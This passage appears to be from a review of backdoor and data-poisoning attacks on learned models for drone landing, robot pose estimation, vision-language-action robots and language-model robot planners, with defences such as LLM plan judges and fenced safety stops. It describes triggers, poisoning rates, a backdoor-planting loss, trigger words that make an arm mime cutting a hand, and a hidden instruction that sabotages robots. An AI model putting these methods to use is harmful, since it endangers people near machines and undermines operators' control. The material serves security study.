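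Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, filmed various landing pads from a custom-built drone and extracted more than 5,000 pictures from the videos. They used 60% of the pictures for training, and they pasted a small chessboard pattern onto 30% of those, or roughly 900, and mislabeled them. The trained network correctly classified 96.4% of clean test pictures and 73.3% of pictures with the chessboard.

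The attack may be stronger than the network's 73.3% accuracy on triggered pictures suggests. The network has 15,241,025 parameters, exactly the number in the image layers of VGG16, a standard network, plus one layer of 1,024 neurons and a single output. It therefore probably sorts pictures into two classes, such as safe and unsafe pads. A trigger that makes the network label every pad unsafe causes no errors on pads that really are unsafe. If half of the test pictures already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, 73.3% accuracy would mean that the trigger worked on about half of the others. Ahmari and colleagues don't give the share of each class or say how an unpoisoned network responds to the chessboard.

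Ahmari and colleagues also describe their system as based on DroNet, a published network for flying drones, but they trained an image classifier. The footage came from real flights, while the trigger existed only in the image files. Mynuddin, Khan and colleagues (2024) had already studied backdoors in drone navigation in *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Navigation Systems*. Ahmari and colleagues caution that such work still needs adapting to real-time flight with limited computing power.

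An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a network mistakes safe landing pads for unsafe ones or the reverse, and the difference matters for a drone. If the network classifies a safe pad as unsafe, a multirotor can hover or fly to another pad until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone can't hover. If it classifies an unsafe pad as safe, the drone may land on whatever is there. Satellite positioning accurate to 2 metres can confirm that the pad is in roughly the right place, but it can't detect a person standing on it.

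Objects on the ground are harder to attack from high up because they look small. With the same camera, a car 1.8 metres wide is 18 pixels wide from 100 metres, and a trigger a tenth as wide as the car is less than 2 pixels wide. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-poisoning attack designed for such images. One version changes the object's class, and another shifts the labelled box to include more of the background, which gives the detector more to learn from when the object is tiny. If a detector shifts a box by 10 pixels, a drone at 100 metres places the object 1 metre from its true position. Huang and colleagues tested the attack on two public collections of overhead images.

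Earlier work on drones dealt more with mapping and computing than with flight. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors in networks that classify land use from aerial photographs, where an error produces a wrong map rather than a crash. It also describes a backdoor in the policy that a group of drones uses to divide up computing tasks. That backdoor cut the policy's performance by about half, but it had no trigger of the kind discussed here.

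None of the landing and detection experiments included flight tests. Doan and colleagues came closest by testing physical triggers on cars filmed by a drone, but their detectors analysed recorded video and did not control the aircraft. These studies therefore show that a network can make errors on aerial images, but they do not measure how often landings fail or drones crash. A drone that keeps training on its own footage during a mission would create another way to poison the data, because the people it films would supply some of the training examples.

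### A wrong position for the gripper

To pick up a part, a robot arm needs the part's pose, which consists of its position (three numbers) and its orientation (three more). *6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned networks that estimate poses from pictures. It drew a 3D object, such as a computer mouse or a banana, into some of the training pictures and moved the labelled pose of the target object by a fixed amount. This change to the label is the three-dimensional counterpart of moving a lane line by 60 pixels. The paper assumes an attacker who can publish a poisoned dataset but doesn't control the training.

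They measure the error by placing a model of the object in the predicted pose and in the reference pose, then averaging the distance between matching points:

ADD = (1/m) Σ |(R̂x + t̂) − (Rx + t)|

Here x runs over the m points of the object's 3D model, R and t are the reference rotation and position, and R̂ and t̂ are the predicted ones. A prediction counts as correct if this distance is less than a tenth of the object's diameter. When the trigger is present, the reference is the pose the attacker chose.

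| Network and object | Poisoning rate | True pose found, no trigger | Attacker's pose found, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 5% | 100% | 56% |
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 15% | 99.9% | 98% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | 5% | 71% | 71% |
| PVNet, can | 5% | 54% | 8% |
| PVNet, can | 20% | 29% | 18% |

Guo and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 100% in all of these rows, because they count any pose that is wrong enough as a success. On PVNet, the trigger always spoiled the estimate but seldom produced the pose the attacker wanted. The unpoisoned networks scored 0% on the same test, so the poisoning caused the errors. At a poisoning rate of 20%, however, PVNet's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 54% to 29%, which any ordinary test would reveal.

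To count as a success, an estimate had to be off by more than 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. The effect on a grasp depends on the clearance on each side of the object, which is

(gripper opening − object width) / 2

A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side of a 5-centimetre can. If the position estimate is 5 centimetres off to the side, one finger comes down on top of the can. If it is 5 centimetres too low, the gripper may hit the table. An angular error of 5 degrees moves the far end of a 20-centimetre part by another 1.7 centimetres. Such errors would likely lead to a dropped part, a damaged tool or a stopped production line. Guo and colleagues didn't test a robot or a grasp, and their triggers were digital.

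The depth camera gave no independent check in this attack because the poisoners altered the depth data along with the colour pictures, and DenseFusion learns from both together, like a jointly trained camera-lidar model in a car. Retraining on clean pictures did not remove the backdoor. It moved the pose estimates for triggered pictures away from the attacker's chosen pose, but they were still wrong.

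#### Small datasets and fixed scenes

LINEMOD, one of the datasets in the study, has 15,783 pictures of 13 objects, or about 1,200 of each. With 80% of them in the training set, a poisoning rate of 5% is about 49 pictures per object. In a factory's set of 300 pictures, the same rate would be 15 pictures, which one contractor could easily supply.

A training set of 300 pictures helps the attacker only if a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned pictures. If a backdoor needs about 50 examples regardless of the size of the dataset, they would make up a sixth of the 300 pictures. An engineer can also look through 300 pictures in an hour, which is impossible with a million road scenes, and can easily see a 5-centimetre error once software draws the labelled pose over the object.

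An industrial robot's fixed scene can help both attackers and defenders. The camera stays at the same distance under the same lamps, so a trigger looks almost the same in training and in use, without the changes in size and light that weakened many triggers on the road. But software can compare each picture with a reference picture of the workplace, and a banana beside the conveyor belt would stand out. An attacker would do better with something that belongs there, such as a label on a supplier's parts.

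### Movements learned from demonstrations

Some newer robots have no separate step for estimating poses. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate", and outputs the next small movement as seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δrₓ, Δr_y, Δr_z, g)

The first six move and turn the hand, and g opens or closes the gripper. The model repeats this for perhaps hundreds of steps, so a backdoor has to affect a whole sequence of movements.

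*BadVLA* (2025) found ordinary data poisoning useless for attacking a robot. When its researchers added a trigger to training images and paired it with random movements, the robot failed every task, even without the trigger. This test was harder than necessary, because random movements give the network nothing consistent to learn. A fixed response, such as always opening the gripper, should be easier to learn.

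The researchers' own method requires control of the training. It first adjusts the part of the model that processes pictures, by minimising

average ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² − α · average ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

where h(x) stands for the features that the model extracts from picture x, h₀(x) for those of the original model, and x′ for the same picture with the trigger. The first term keeps the features of ordinary pictures as they were. The second pushes the features of triggered pictures far away from them, with α setting its strength. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns what to do with the strange features, so when the trigger appears it produces meaningless movements.

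In simulated tasks with a red mug as the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded 95% to 100% of the time without the mug and at most 5% of the time with it. The original model succeeded at least 93% of the time with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures. The attacker can choose when the robot fails but cannot control what it does instead.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) offers a reason why supplying poisoned data may not be enough. In the invented stop-sign example, the sticker had its own weight, but in a robot model, clean and poisoned demonstrations can pull shared weights in conflicting directions. When only a few demonstrations are poisoned, the clean ones have more influence on training. The paper's attack therefore trains separate sets of added weights on the two kinds of demonstration. It needs only 1% poisoned data, but the attacker has to control training,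 so a dishonest data supplier couldn't carry it out.

Researchers don't always distinguish between these threat models. *AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks, classes BadVLA as data poisoning, while the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists it under manipulation of training. The survey's description fits better, since BadVLA's attacker changes the loss function. *AttackVLA* also describes an attack, TabVLA, that makes a robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appears, which is more dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy.

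The triggers can be ordinary. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and includes demonstrations on a real robot arm. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in the arm's starting position, so the camera picture contains no suspicious object. In its examples, the arm fails to put a block into a cup and barely moves a tennis ball. On a production line, an arm usually starts from the same position every time, so an attacker would need a way to change it, and someone with that much access to the controller could probably do damage without a backdoor.

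Other physical demonstrations also rely on more than poisoned data. *Robot Collapse* (2024) presents TrojanRobot, which adds a backdoored vision-language model to a robot arm's software, though the attack can fail when that model confuses similar-looking objects. *BEAT* (2025) assumes that the attacker publishes a tampered model for others to download. A robot told to clean the room might then see a knife, pick it up and put it on the sofa. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses printed triggers against a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It notes that an attacker outside the robot can change only part of what the robot senses, a difficulty that earlier researchers had overlooked.

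### A word that changes the plan

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks robots that use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. The robot's developer leaves the language model unchanged on a server and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that accompanies each request and adapts the model to, say, kitchen work. The attacker either supplies poisoned examples for this training or does the training.

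With two trigger words and 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100% on seven language models. A plan got full marks only if it contained every harmful step. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans were harmless. When the attacker used ten trigger words picked by rule of thumb, other unusual words set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time. Choosing the words through a search on the language model reduced this to 2.5%, but the search requires more knowledge than a supplier of examples might have.

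In a physical demonstration, the researchers told a robot arm on a mobile base to "serve apple herical". The arm put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes a version in which the trigger was the letters "CF". The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but it does not provide a success rate for physical runs.

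Someone also has to add the trigger word to the request, and a person who can do that may be able to ask for something harmful directly, unless the planner refuses. The backdoor is mainly useful because "serve apple herical" looks like a typing error in the robot's records. A sticker on a road sign, by contrast, requires no access to the car's commands.

#### Checking the plan before the robot moves

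*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence by members of the same group, uses a second language model to judge the robot's actions instead of looking for the trigger. The software removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then shows the second model one action at a time, along with the earlier actions. It updates the description after each approved action. This is meant to catch harm spread over several steps. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it.

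They added harmful steps to household plans and tested six judges on them. For comparison, each judge also assessed the whole plan at once. The table gives the results for three of the judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were justified.

| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
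|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, PROTEA mainly added false alarms. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 43% of the harmless ones with PROTEA, compared with 7% when given the whole plan at once. Altaweel and colleagues explain that the judges flagged single actions, such as walking towards a bin, too readily. PROTEA helped three other models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when given the whole plan at once. All six models are now old, and a current one might judge better.

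The test didn't include plans produced by MuTRAP's triggers, although a harmful step should look the same to the judge whatever caused it. A bigger limitation is that PROTEA needs a plan in words. "Pick up the can" is a harmless instruction even if a poisoned network's estimate of the can's position is off by 5 centimetres. A vision-language-action model may also output only movements, with no plan in words to check.

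#### Malicious instructions to an untampered model

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) also calls its attack a backdoor, but the attack involves no poisoned data. The provider of a robot controller adds a hidden rule to the language model's standing instructions that the robot must stop after a certain sequence of three movements. By the definition used here for cars, this is not a backdoor in the model, because the model is following its instructions and nobody has tampered with its training or weights. Deleting the rule removes the problem completely, whereas a poisoned model would keep its backdoor even if its instructions were changed.

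In simulation, four-legged robots had four minutes to leave a room. After the trigger, they failed in 269 of 270 runs; in the other run, the robot escaped before the researchers could set off the attack. Without the trigger, they failed in 30 of 270. Obidov and colleagues inserted the three movements that form the trigger into the robot's memory by hand, so the runs don't show how soon the sequence would occur naturally. An efficient robot would seldom make it, because it includes a step to the right followed by a step back to the left. The robot's user can't see the hidden rule, but the company hosting the model could scan for it.

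### Stops that work without a camera

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude from their demonstration that the threat "can be fatal". The danger depends on what surrounds the robot. Industrial arms often work behind a fence or a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts a beam. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires robots to have a protective stop that such devices can trigger, as well as an emergency stop.

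A related standard, ISO 13855, sets out how far the light curtain must be from the danger. In simplified form, the distance is

S = K·T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the system needs to stop the machine, and C is an allowance for reaching through the beams. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a stopping time of half a second, the curtain must be 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. No learned network takes part in this stop, so a backdoor in the robot's vision cannot delay it. Cars have nothing comparable, because nobody can fence off a public road.

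The protection is weaker for robots that share a space with people. Some limit the force of a collision using values from the specification ISO/TS 15066, which suit blunt contact. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 when applied by a blade touching a tenth of a square centimetre. An arm that passes a force test with an empty gripper may therefore still be dangerous with a knife, so safety assessors have to consider every tool it could pick up.

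A safety system can also depend on a learned network. If a robot slows down when a neural network detects a person approaching in its camera images, a trigger that hides people from the network disables that protection. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires outside assessment of certain safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. It is less clear whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

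Networks that detect landing pads, estimate poses and plan robot actions have all learned triggers from poisoned examples, so there is good evidence that the learning mechanism generalises beyond cars. The evidence that it could cause injuries is weak, because most physical demonstrations gave the attacker more control than data poisoning alone would, and the most alarming one used a toy hand. Inside a fenced cell, a backdoor mainly threatens the product and the machinery. A mobile robot in a kitchen is closer to a self-driving car, because people are within reach and much of their protection depends on software.

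Drones have the fewest fallback options because a multirotor falls when its power is cut, whereas a robot arm stops and its brakes hold it in place. A drone needs a backup that keeps it flying without the neural network that may be poisoned, such as returning to its take-off point by satellite navigation. Returning works only if the drone has enough battery left and the take-off point is still clear.
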